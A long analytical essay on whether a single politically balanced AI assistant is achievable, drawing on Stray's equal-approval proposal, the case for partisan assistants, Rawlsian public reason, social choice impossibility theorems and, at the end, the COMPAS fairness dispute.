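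The result also depends on whom the developer surveys. Stray mentions research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. He thinks all users should get the same answer. But a developer would probably find different sides in a survey in Armenia than in one in Azerbaijan, and might find in a worldwide survey that most people have no opinion.

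Fringe views are harder still, because whether a view counts as fringe depends partly on who is asking and why. Stray would not normally have an assistant argue for a flat earth, because hedging such a well-supported fact would be tiresome. But if the user believes the earth is flat, Stray thinks the answer should include the best arguments for that belief, in the hope that the arguments against it will be more convincing. And if an important policy came to depend on the earth's shape, perhaps everyone should see the arguments for both sides.

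Critics may worry that repeating dangerous ideas spreads them. Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with enough followers to cause a real controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for extreme cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

Counting people also gives groups a reason to exaggerate their size. Stray warns that someone could plant text in a model's training data to make a position seem more common. Wikipedia has a similar problem with canvassing, where editors recruit supporters to sway a decision. Its administrators banned Sanger for this in 2026, and Techdirt explains that the rule exists to keep decisions open to all editors and their scrutiny. A survey of randomly chosen people would be harder to skew this way than training data or a Wikipedia discussion, though respondents could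 still misreport their approval to sway the result.

### When the sides are unequal

Equal approval gives a small side as much influence as a large one. Suppose 90% of people are on one side of an issue. One answer has an approval score of 0.80 with them and 0.50 with the minority, and another scores 0.60 with both. The first averages 0.77 across the population, but the equal-approval rule picks the second, which averages 0.60. Someone who did not know which side she would be on might well prefer the first, since she would have a 90% chance of being in the majority.

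Stray and colleagues accept that other forms of balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's size, may sometimes be better. They prefer equal approval as a starting point partly because small groups often have less power, so the rule tends to help those who need it. They give the same reason in reply to the criticism that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing inequality. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. But some small groups are powerful, and on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, equal approval could give a rich minority more influence over the answer than its numbers would.

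A side may also be mistaken about the facts. Stray and colleagues surveyed people on questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They argue that most real controversies involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are about which sources to trust. They expect the rule to favour accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this.

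One reason to doubt this view is that the two sides may disagree about facts. If one side believes that vaccines cause autism, its members are likely to disapprove of an answer that plainly denies it, and the other side will disapprove of an answer that affirms it. The answer with the highest equal approval might then be one that wrongly treats the question as open.

The research proposal lists telling the truth as a separate goal from winning trust across political divisions, which suggests a remedy. A developer could first discard inaccurate answers and then apply maximum equal approval to the rest. Someone would still have to decide which answers are inaccurate, and a side that distrusts the usual experts may not accept that decision.

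## The view that a shared neutral assistant is the wrong aim

Some critics of a shared neutral assistant want many assistants with declared outlooks, so people can choose one as they would a newspaper. Others want assistants to give the true or just answer, even when one side rejects it. These positions are hard to combine because people who favour many assistants usually distrust any single arbiter, while putting truth or justice first requires someone to judge what is true or just.

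### The case for many assistants

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for many assistants rather than one in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that a company that adjusts its system to satisfy one group will make it look biased to another. Democracies face the same problem with newspapers, and they rely on a free and varied press instead of looking for one unbiased paper. LeCun expects people to use assistants for most of what they do in the digital world, and he thinks democracy would be in danger if a handful of companies on the US west coast controlled them. He wants companies to release models that anyone can download and adapt, so that communities can add their own values to a minimum set of shared safeguards.

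LeCun's employer at the time, Meta, released such models and so had an interest in the argument, but he has kept making it since he left. In 2026 he told a technology conference in Paris that democracy would be "in big trouble" without a variety of assistants, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

Competition also limits the damage any one developer can do. If everybody uses the same assistant, few people will notice when it leaves out something important, but if some people use a rival, they might notice. Mattox and Krosse apply this reasoning to governments in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*. They cite a DeepSeek model that would not say directly whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, because a yes or no might not fit the Chinese government's position. Their argument supports competition, but it does not show that any assistant should be partisan,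 because competing assistants could all try to be neutral.

In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), the Stanford political economist Andy Hall says that separate models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone. But he also asks whether it is good for people to have an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

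Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that a single assistant for everybody will also be a worse product. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy but unacceptable from one that gives technical support. A system that has to work in every setting must suit the least forgiving one, so it becomes bland everywhere, however capable it is. They would let each community shape the rules of the assistants it uses. In politics, though, a shared assistant can avoid some of this blandness by writing one-sided texts on request. For example, campaigns on both sides of the abortion debate could ask it for leaflets.

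Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that reasonable people would eventually agree given enough time and information. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued in a 1999 essay that every consensus leaves somebody out, and that people who find no real conflict in ordinary politics may express their anger outside it. Mouffe wanted democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. From this point of view, a calm summary of both sides' arguments on abortion could make a struggle over the law look like a topic for private reflection.

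But Mouffe's adversaries have to confront one another, and people who each consult their own camp's assistant may never do so. Her argument therefore supports partisan assistants only if people also hear from the other side's assistant. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that this can help. In one experiment, some participants spent five minutes learning about immigration from a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party, while others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. Each participant then chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party and completing an exercise about their own death. But the researchers assigned people to the opposing chatbot, and in a market people would choose their own assistant.

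### Newspapers and the Fairness Doctrine

In 1870, almost 90% of the urban American daily newspapers that covered politics advertised their connection to a party, as Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture*. In the twentieth century, printing became cheaper, journalism became a profession, and papers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology. So a market that starts with partisan products may later produce neutral ones.

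From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcast stations to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. The rationale was partly that frequencies were scarce, so the market could not be relied on to give Americans all the relevant arguments. Critics said networks avoided contentious issues for fear of having to give airtime to everyone who wanted it. The Federal Communications Commission dropped the doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that new technology had given Americans a wide range of news sources. It formally removed the rule in 2011, according to a former commissioner quoted in *Governing the News* (Jacob 2025).

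The doctrine's history is evidence against forcing companies to be balanced. It is less relevant to a company that chooses balance, which has no regulator to fear and no duty to give time to every group that asks. The scarcity argument could support either side today. Anyone can write instructions that give an assistant a political outlook, but LeCun himself says only a few companies can afford to train the underlying models. If many partisan assistants run on the same few models, they may share the same gaps.

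### Grok and Arya

Elon Musk's Grok and Gab's Arya are meant as alternatives to the mainstream assistants. Musk presents Grok as a corrective to "woke" AI, though he has also promised to make it politically neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a change he made in July 2025, after Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day a new version answered that the threat was low fertility. Newspaper owners can also change their paper's line overnight, but their readers can see the result on the page, while a Grok user would have to ask the same question twice to notice.

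Gab, a far-right social network, is open about the outlook of its model, Arya. Thalen's *Based AI* reports that Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, called on fellow Christians to join the "AI arms race". Gab's Parallel Polis Podcast, in *Building Based AI and Redefining the AI Landscape*, says the aim is to counterbalance "a largely liberal-driven AI narrative". Torba has also advertised Arya as the only model that consistently tests as right-wing. Arya did score far to the right in Brookings' quizzes, while Grok's position depended on the quiz. The Foundation to Combat Antisemitism, which criticises Arya's lack of safeguards, objects that outsiders cannot tell from a label like "right-wing" how the model will behave. The label also does not show whether Arya will get the facts right.

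### Sorting, and the need for a default

If people could choose between partisan assistants, many would pick one from their own side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered 293 American adults a choice between two fact-checking chatbots. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one, which may reflect their opinion of the outlets more than their ideology.

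Yet this sorting may matter less for beliefs about facts than critics fear. In a second experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. Trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly confirmed it, and trust in a false headline fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly rejected it. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that people gained less trust in a true headline when both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own politics. But people also followed the chatbots' mistakes, and their trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 when a chatbot wrongly called it false.

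He and colleagues told both chatbots to consult independent fact-checkers where possible, and both were right about most headlines. A company that builds a partisan assistant has no obligation to do the same. The experiment therefore suggests that partisan assistants could inform people well or mislead them, depending on how accurate they are.

Even if many partisan assistants were available, general-purpose products would still need a default answer. People who want help with a tax form or a school essay do not want to declare their politics first, and many use whatever assistant comes with their phone or their job. Hall faced this problem when he built a prototype for *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. His app gives a neutral answer first, then lets users read one from an openly ideological persona, such as a libertarian. He considered asking people to choose a persona at the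 start, but thought this could be cumbersome because most conversations are not about politics.

Choosing a faction's assistant would still leave disagreements within that faction unresolved. A reader of Hall's post wished the personas had included an "Old School Republican". Conservatives disagree about trade and foreign wars, so the maker of a conservative assistant would have to decide whether to take a side on those issues or present both sides.

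### Truth and justice before balance

Critics who put truth first object that false balance makes weak claims look strong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that lets readers conclude Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because nobody has proved he was born in Kenya. The conclusion is right, but the wording makes it sound doubtful. False claims can sway readers even when fact-checked, so an assistant that repeats one to rebut it may still spread it.

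Something similar can happen with moral judgments. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the decision to the user. Google soon fixed the answer, but critics see the same fault in balanced answers on live political questions. Suppose an assistant in the United States in 1850 had looked for answers on slavery that supporters and opponents approved of equally. It would have presented a grave wrong as one of two options, and a survey measuring that approval would probably have left out enslaved people.

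Hall warns that balance can also protect the status quo, as do Fisher and colleagues. A developer who chooses which views to include by how many people hold them may leave out new ideas, which have few supporters at first. If undecided voters tend to vote no on a ballot measure, an assistant that presents both cases and recommends neither may help the side that wants no change.

The complaint about ballot measures concerns effects. Philosophers distinguish neutral aims (not trying to favour anyone) from neutral effects (leaving everyone equally well placed). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually set neutral effects aside, though at least one philosopher thinks they do so too quickly. Stray does not promise neutral effects either, since he accepts that better arguments should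 win people over, so the complaint does not refute anything he claims. A critic can still reply that people have to live with the effects, whatever the developer intended.

### When no agreed test can settle the matter

Defenders of balance reply that people have no agreed test for settling questions of value. Stray and colleagues go further, holding that a question has no single objective answer if it depends at any point on values that people dispute. Defenders of balance don't need a claim that strong. Even if there is a right answer about abortion, supporters and opponents of legal abortion have no shared way to establish it, and a company that enforced its own answer would be asking one side to trust its judgment.

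John Rawls's political philosophy offers a deeper version of this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that almost everyone in this tradition believes people can reason well and still disagree deeply, so they ask whether political principles are acceptable to others, and not only whether they are true. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Opposing factions could likewise accept the same assistant, one for its fairness and the other for its usefulness.

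Rawls's theory is less helpful to defenders of a shared assistant for two reasons. First, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and exempts the media. The theory therefore does not require a private company to make its assistant neutral, although an assistant that explained a government agency's decisions would be a closer case. Second, the agreement Rawls describes may cover very little. The essay *reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* objects that reasonable people disagree about most political issues, with only a few, highly abstract exceptions. Both sides might agree that an assistant should treat them fairly, and still disagree about whether its answer on abortion is fair.

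The reply about missing tests does not apply to factual claims that people can check against evidence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) presents a standard of neutrality for American politics that treats factual questions differently from questions about what should happen. Under this standard, an answer scores lower if it treats well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals. An assistant can therefore put truth first on factual questions and still be shared, provided enough people on each side accept the evidence.

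Some moral questions are also settled in practice. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats abortion and Catalan independence as contested but Nazism as morally settled. Few people would object to an assistant that condemned Nazism. But agreement is a poor guide to justice, because slavery was still contested in 1850. Rawls has a better reason to refuse balance in such cases, since he gives weight only to views that treat other people as free and equal. That rules out the defence of slavery, however many people support it. It does not settle abortion, because opponents say the other side denies the fetus equal standing, and supporters say a ban denies it to women.

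### What would defeat the idea of a shared assistant

Supporters of many assistants would have to show that people who chose a partisan assistant ended up at least as well informed as people who used a balanced one, and no more hostile to the other side. The experiments by He and colleagues took most participants about 20 minutes, which is too short to show the effects of using one assistant for a year. Supporters would also have to say which assistant a school or a phone maker should give to everybody. If they choose one that is balanced by default, they have accepted a shared assistant and want partisan ones as well.

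People who put truth first would have to show that accuracy and acceptance conflict on many political questions. If most people accept corrections that hurt their own side, an assistant can be accurate and remain acceptable to both sides. The fact-checking results are encouraging, although people can believe a correction without accepting the assistant that made it.

Those who put justice first have a harder task. On a question like abortion, they would need a way to identify the just answer without leaving the decision to whoever controls the assistant. Otherwise they would have to argue that a company's wrong answer, repeated to millions of users, would do less harm than a balanced one.

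## Do the theorems of social choice rule it out?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. It is best known for its impossibility theorems. Habib and colleagues present their case against a shared assistant as related to the most famous of these. The theorems matter here because a developer needs some rule for choosing answers, even an unwritten one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary preference training already combines raters' judgments in much the same way as a known voting method. But showing that such rules have limits doesn't establish a limit on what people will accept.

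### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions when there are three or more options. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and the rule combines these rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

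- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle in which each option beats the next (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher (weak Pareto).
- There is nobody whose strict preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants (non-dictatorship).
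- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Independence is the least obvious of these, and the Borda count violates it. With four options, the Borda count gives four points to each person's favourite, three to her second choice, two to her third and one to her last. If one person ranks the options W, X, Y, Z and two others rank them X, W, Y, Z, then X comes first with 11 points and W second with 10. If the first person now moves X to the bottom of her list, X drops to 9 points and W comes first. Nobody has changed their mind about whether W is better than X, yet the collective ranking of the two has reversed. Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids this problem, but can produce a circle.

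Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a procedure that turns every possible set of rankings into one ranking while meeting the other four conditions. It does not show that a given set of people lacks an answer they would all accept. In the earlier abortion example, answer A argues that abortion should be legal, B argues that it should be illegal, and C presents both arguments. Supporters of legal abortion rank them A, C, B, and opponents rank them B, C, A. If everyone accepts their first two choices, C is acceptable to all, but if everyone accepts only their first choice, no answer is. The rankings are the same either way, so a theorem about rankings cannot show whether an answer acceptable to everyone exists.

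People's preferences may also be more orderly than the first condition assumes. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if options lie along a line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then pairwise majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top. Answers on abortion might well line up like this, from A through C to B. But if 51 people out of 101 like A best, the median person is one of them, so A wins even if the other 50 like it least.

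Choosing partly by chance has the same drawback. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose training models towards a rule that gives each answer a probability and meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to chance. This rule always picks any answer that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, so the 51 people would still get A every time.

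A developer could instead ask for less than a full ranking by no longer requiring ties to carry over from one pair of options to the next. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If that group includes everybody, the rule can discard an answer that everyone likes less than another, but it treats A, B and C as tied because somebody would veto ranking any one of them above another. Stray's Pareto frontier has a similar limitation, because he needs to compare the sides' approval scores to choose among the answers on it.

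Scores and grades carry more information than rankings, so using them is another way to avoid the theorem. One rule ranks options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, it meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow accepted the point late in life. In 2012, he said of having voters call each option good or bad instead of ranking them, "This changes the nature of voting."

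### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no rule can, for every possible set of preferences, both respect unanimous preferences and leave people free to decide private matters for themselves.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) calls Lewd and Prude. Lewd wants to read the book, but would rather make Prude read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. If each decides for himself whether to read it, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

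Something similar could happen with an assistant's essay in favour of legal abortion. A supporter might care most about getting opponents to read it, and an opponent might rather read it herself than have it strengthen a supporter's convictions. If each controls her own assistant, the supporter reads the essay and the opponent doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. But this conflict only arises when people care a great deal about what others read, and Sen's theorem does not imply that they usually do. The conflict is also about who should decide what each person reads, so it doesn't settle whether both sides would accept a balanced answer.

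### When people only accept or reject

Now suppose each person sorts the answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and has no preference among the answers within each group. Inada (1964), in *A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule*, extended Arrow's work on when majority voting gives consistent results and showed that it does when everyone's preferences take this form. The matching voting method is approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like and the option with the most votes wins.

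Approval voting meets Arrow's other conditions here. Ranking answers by their number of approvals cannot produce a cycle. An answer that everyone accepts beats one that everyone rejects, and nobody is a dictator. Independence also holds, because the gap between two answers' totals is the number of people who accept only the first of the two minus the number who accept only the second, and neither number depends on any third answer.

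Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, showed that approval voting is the only rule that meets independence and weak Pareto, treats all voters alike, and ties any two options when everyone is indifferent between them. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, had already proved that when preferences are yes-or-no, approval voting always elects a candidate no rival would beat in a head-to-head majority vote.

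A voting rule with these good properties can still pick a winner that one side rejects. Suppose 70 people support legal abortion and 30 oppose it. Sixty-five supporters and one opponent accept answer A, for a total of 66 approvals. Forty-one supporters and 24 opponents accept answer C, for a total of 65. Approval voting picks A, although 29 of the 30 opponents reject it and most people on each side accept C. A developer who wants an answer that both sides accept has to count each side's approvals separately, as Stray does.

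Maniquet and Mongin also found that the impossibility returns if the collective verdict must be yes-or-no too. No rule that sorts the options into just two classes, a better and a worse, can satisfy independence, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together, at least when there are three or more options. That seems to be a problem for any developer who wants a list of acceptable answers.

Their paper illustrates the problem with two voters and three candidates. For the abortion question, suppose the candidates are answer A, answer C and a refusal to discuss the subject, and that one person accepts only A and the other only C. A rule that puts the most widely accepted answers in the better class will choose A and C, which have one approval each. If the first person then comes to accept C as well, C has two approvals, and A drops into the worse class with the refusal. Nobody has changed their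 mind about A or the refusal, but the rule no longer ranks A above the refusal, which breaks independence.

This is less serious for an assistant than it sounds, because independence does not distinguish between accepting two answers and rejecting both. Suppose one person accepts both answers and another rejects both. Both people are indifferent between the answers, so independence requires the rule to treat them alike when it compares that pair. But someone who wants to know which answers are acceptable needs to tell these two people apart. Maniquet and Mongin point out that their proof relies on this ambiguity in indifference, and that the dictatorial conclusion "would collapse" without it.

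A developer can avoid the problem by asking people whether they accept each answer. She could call an answer acceptable if at least 60% of each side accepts it. This rule works for every combination of verdicts, ranks unanimously accepted answers above unanimously rejected ones, and has no dictator. It breaks Arrow's version of independence, but an answer's result depends only on people's verdicts on that answer, which is a reasonable substitute. On some questions no answer may pass, because of people's opinions of the answers tested, which a better voting rule would not change.

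### When every two people share an acceptable answer

Another branch of social choice theory concerns when local agreement leads to wider agreement. In *Voting in agreeable societies*, Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008) consider voters who each accept an unbroken stretch of positions along a political line. They show that if every two voters accept some position in common, at least one position is acceptable to everybody.

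Suppose 0 on the line is an answer that only argues for legal abortion and 10 is one that only argues against it. One person accepts 0 to 5, another 3 to 8 and a third 4 to 10. The highest starting point is 4 and the lowest end point is 5, so all three accept everything from 4 to 5. The same reasoning works for any number of people, provided every two of them have a position in common. The person whose range starts highest and the person whose range ends lowest then share a position, so the highest starting point can't be above the lowest end point.

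The result applies only when answers differ in one way, but real answers differ in many. Suppose a developer can build an answer on abortion from any mixture of statistics, personal stories and moral arguments. One reader accepts any answer without moral arguments, a second accepts any answer without statistics, and a third accepts any answer without stories. Any two of them can agree on an answer made up only of the ingredient they both accept, such as stories for the first two. But no answer suits all three, because each ingredient is unacceptable to one of them.

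The mixtures can be drawn as a triangle, with each reader accepting one of its edges. Any two edges meet at a corner, but all three never meet at one point. Eduard Helly proved in 1913 that if answers vary along *d* dimensions and every group of *d* + 1 people shares an acceptable answer, then at least one answer is acceptable to everyone. On a line, the condition applies to every two people, and in the two-dimensional triangle, to every three. When answers vary along many dimensions, a developer learns very little from checking pairs or even small groups.

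Agreement between every two people is again enough, in any number of dimensions, if each person has a separate acceptable range on every dimension and accepts any answer that falls within all her ranges. Someone might want between 100 and 300 words, and no more than a slight tilt, whatever the length. A developer could then find a length that suits everybody and a tilt that suits everybody, and combine them. But people often trade one feature against another. A reader may forgive a tilt in a two-sentence answer and object to the same tilt in a long one, and then agreement between every two people may not be enough.

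Even when the possible answers can be arranged on a line, the results assume that someone who accepts two answers also accepts everything in between. That assumption can fail in politics. A committed supporter of legal abortion might accept either an answer that argues her case or a refusal to discuss the subject, but reject a half-hearted answer in between.

Berg and colleagues also prove weaker results for less agreeable groups. If at least two people in every group of three share an acceptable position on the line, then some position is acceptable to at least half the population. When the population has two camps, that half may be just one of them. Suppose half the people accept exactly the positions from 0 to 3 and the other half accept exactly those from 7 to 10. Any three people include two from the same camp, so the condition holds, but no position is acceptable to both camps.

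The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions, *d*, increases. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) considers people who each accept a separate range on every dimension, and proves that some position suits at least 1/(2*d*) of the population. That is half in one dimension and a quarter in two. Berg and colleagues mention a two-dimensional example in which no position suits more than three-eighths, so the guarantee for two dimensions can't be higher than that.

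A slightly stronger condition gives a much stronger result. If at least three people in every group of four share an acceptable position on the line, then some position is acceptable to everyone except at most one person. But this condition will almost certainly fail in a country of millions, because two people who reject every possible answer are enough to break it. A single such person breaks the condition that every two people share an acceptable position.

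The theorems are therefore more useful when applied to sides than to individuals. A developer could count an answer as acceptable to a side if 60% of its members accept it, then check whether any answer is acceptable to every side. With two sides the geometry adds nothing, since they either share an answer or don't. With three or more, as there might be on immigration, it shows that each pair of sides may share an answer even if no answer is acceptable to all of them. In the triangle example, two answers would give every reader something acceptable. Mathematicians call the smallest number of positions that achieves this the piercing number, and *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) surveys what they know about it. If the piercing number is two, no single default answer can suit everyone, but a choice of two could.

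### Gaming the feedback

So far we have assumed that people report their views honestly. In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if a rule uses people's rankings to choose one of three or more possible winners, and nobody is a dictator, then in some situations a person can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. In the Borda example, the first person can get her favourite, W, by pretending to dislike X. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly replied that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

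Approval voting resists this kind of manipulation when people's preferences are yes-or-no. Brams and Fishburn prove that such a voter can never do better than to approve everything she finds acceptable and nothing else. This no longer holds once people distinguish three or more levels of preference. Suppose a supporter of legal abortion likes answer A best, tolerates C and rejects B. Approving C helps to keep B from winning, but it may also make A lose to C.

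Maximum equal approval relies on graded scores, so sides can game it too. Suppose three answers receive these honest scores:

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, and the rule picks the second because its scores are closest to equal. Suppose side 1 reports 0.40 for the second answer instead of 0.68. The third answer then scores higher than the second with both sides, so the second is no longer on the frontier. The rule now picks the first answer because its scores are closer to equal than the third's. Side 1 has raised its real approval from 0.68 to 0.74 by understating its approval of the compromise, while side 2's approval has fallen from 0.69 to 0.48.

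Even a report of 0.47 would have worked, because the third answer would then tie with the second on side 1 and beat it on side 2. But about 31% of side 1 would have to report 0 to bring the average down from 0.68 to 0.47, assuming the dishonest members would otherwise have given the second answer their side's average score. One person in a large random survey has almost no chance of changing the result, but an organised campaign might change it if the developer relied on feedback from volunteers.

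Lying can also backfire. If side 2 expects the trick, it can report 0.40 for the first answer instead of 0.48. The first answer's difference grows to 0.34, and the third answer wins. Side 1 then gets an answer it really scores at 0.47, which is much worse than the compromise it tried to avoid.

Another problem arises even when people have only yes-or-no preferences, and it comes from testing a small number of answers. If the rule picks the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, an answer can lose because too many people on one side accept it. Suppose 70% of side 1 and 55% of side 2 accept one answer, while 52% and 62% accept another. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the second answer wins. But if enough members of side 1 who accept only the first answer say they reject it, its approval on their side falls to 60%, the gap shrinks to 5 points, and it wins.

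Whether this happens depends on how the developer measures imbalance, and Stray and colleagues list several ways. She could instead choose the answer whose lower score is highest. Extra approval could then never make an answer lose, and the first answer here would win without any lying, since its lower score is 55% and the other's is 52%. But this rule would not stop the trick with the three answers, because the first answer's lower score is 0.48 and the third's is 0.47.

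Honest people can also distort the scores by using the scale differently. Suppose members of side 2 agree with survey statements more readily than members of side 1, which raises all of side 2's scores in the table by 0.20. Subtracting this gives 0.28, 0.49 and 0.55, and the rule would then pick the third answer instead of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ greatly, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility applies again. Asking each side whether it accepts an answer reduces this problem. A side with high standards will accept fewer answers, but its own standards are the right ones to use if the aim is to find something it accepts.

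### From single answers to the whole assistant

People use an assistant for many questions, and an assistant made of widely accepted answers may still not be widely accepted. Suppose five people judge its answers on three issues:

| Person | Abortion | Immigration | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 2 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
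| 4 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Three people out of five accept each answer, yet three of the five reject most of the answers. Those three would prefer a rival assistant that gave the opposite answer on every issue, if they accepted its answers on exactly the issues where they reject the current ones. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the political writer Moisei Ostrogorski, in which the majority's choice between whole packages conflicts with its choices issue by issue. The table also illustrates a paradox that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976, in which most voters are on the losing side of most votes even though the majority wins every vote.

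This situation cannot happen if people accept at least 75% of the answers on average. For more than half the people to reject more than half the answers, more than a quarter of all verdicts must be rejections. In the table, people accept 60% of the answers on average.

Answers that win approval separately can also contradict one another. Suppose a majority believes that a fetus is a person, and a different majority believes that the law should protect every person, even before birth. Only people who believe both are committed to a ban on abortion, and they may be a minority. An assistant that stated the majority view each time would then affirm both premises but deny that abortion should be banned. Balanced answers avoid this contradiction because they affirm neither premise.

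A person who requires every answer to be acceptable is very hard to satisfy. Suppose an assistant answers 20 political questions, and she has a 70% chance of accepting each answer, independently of the others. The chance that she accepts all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. If she asks only three questions, the chance rises to 34%. Few people are likely to ask an assistant 20 political questions in one sitting, though they may hear about the answers it gives other people.

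Independence between answers is an unrealistic assumption, because someone who rejects a balanced answer on abortion may well reject one on guns for the same reason. At one extreme, the same 70% of people accept every answer, and the assistant satisfies 70% of the population. For a less extreme case, suppose 60% of people are easy to please and accept each answer with a 95% chance, while the other 40% accept each with a chance of only 32.5%. Average acceptance is still 70%. The table shows what share of people would accept the assistant, depending on how many bad answers out of 20 they will put up with:

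| Rejected answers tolerated | Everyone has a 70% chance per answer | 60% easy to please, 40% hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 22% |
| 2 | 4% | 55% |
| 5 | 42% | 60% |
| 8 | 89% | 60% |

Tolerance makes a large difference in the first column. A person who can overlook eight bad answers is very likely to accept the assistant, and people who find it useful for other things may well overlook that many. When people are strict, correlation increases acceptance because it concentrates the rejections in one group and leaves the others content. When people are tolerant, it reduces acceptance because the hard-to-please group rejects too many answers to accept the assistant, while evenly spread rejections would have driven away few users.

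But concentrating the rejections is a poor way to satisfy opposed factions. A developer who wanted to please as many strict people as possible would do best to displease the same people every time. If the 40% who are hard to please came equally from two factions of the same size, the assistant could keep about 60% of each. If they all belonged to one faction, it would lose four-fifths of that faction. The figures in the table would be the same in both cases.

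## Do the fairness impossibility results rule it out?

Other impossibility results concern how a system treats two groups of people, regardless of what those people prefer. They come from research on algorithms that make predictions about individuals, and became famous through a dispute over a tool used in American courts. They apply to a political assistant whenever it has to judge whether something is true, such as a politician's claim. If one side makes false claims more often than the other, an assistant that sometimes errs cannot treat the sides equally in every sense that people care about.

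### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending.

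| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |
| Share with a higher-risk rating among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low-risk rating among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, and that an unbiased test will produce unequal error rates when the groups' scores are distributed differently.

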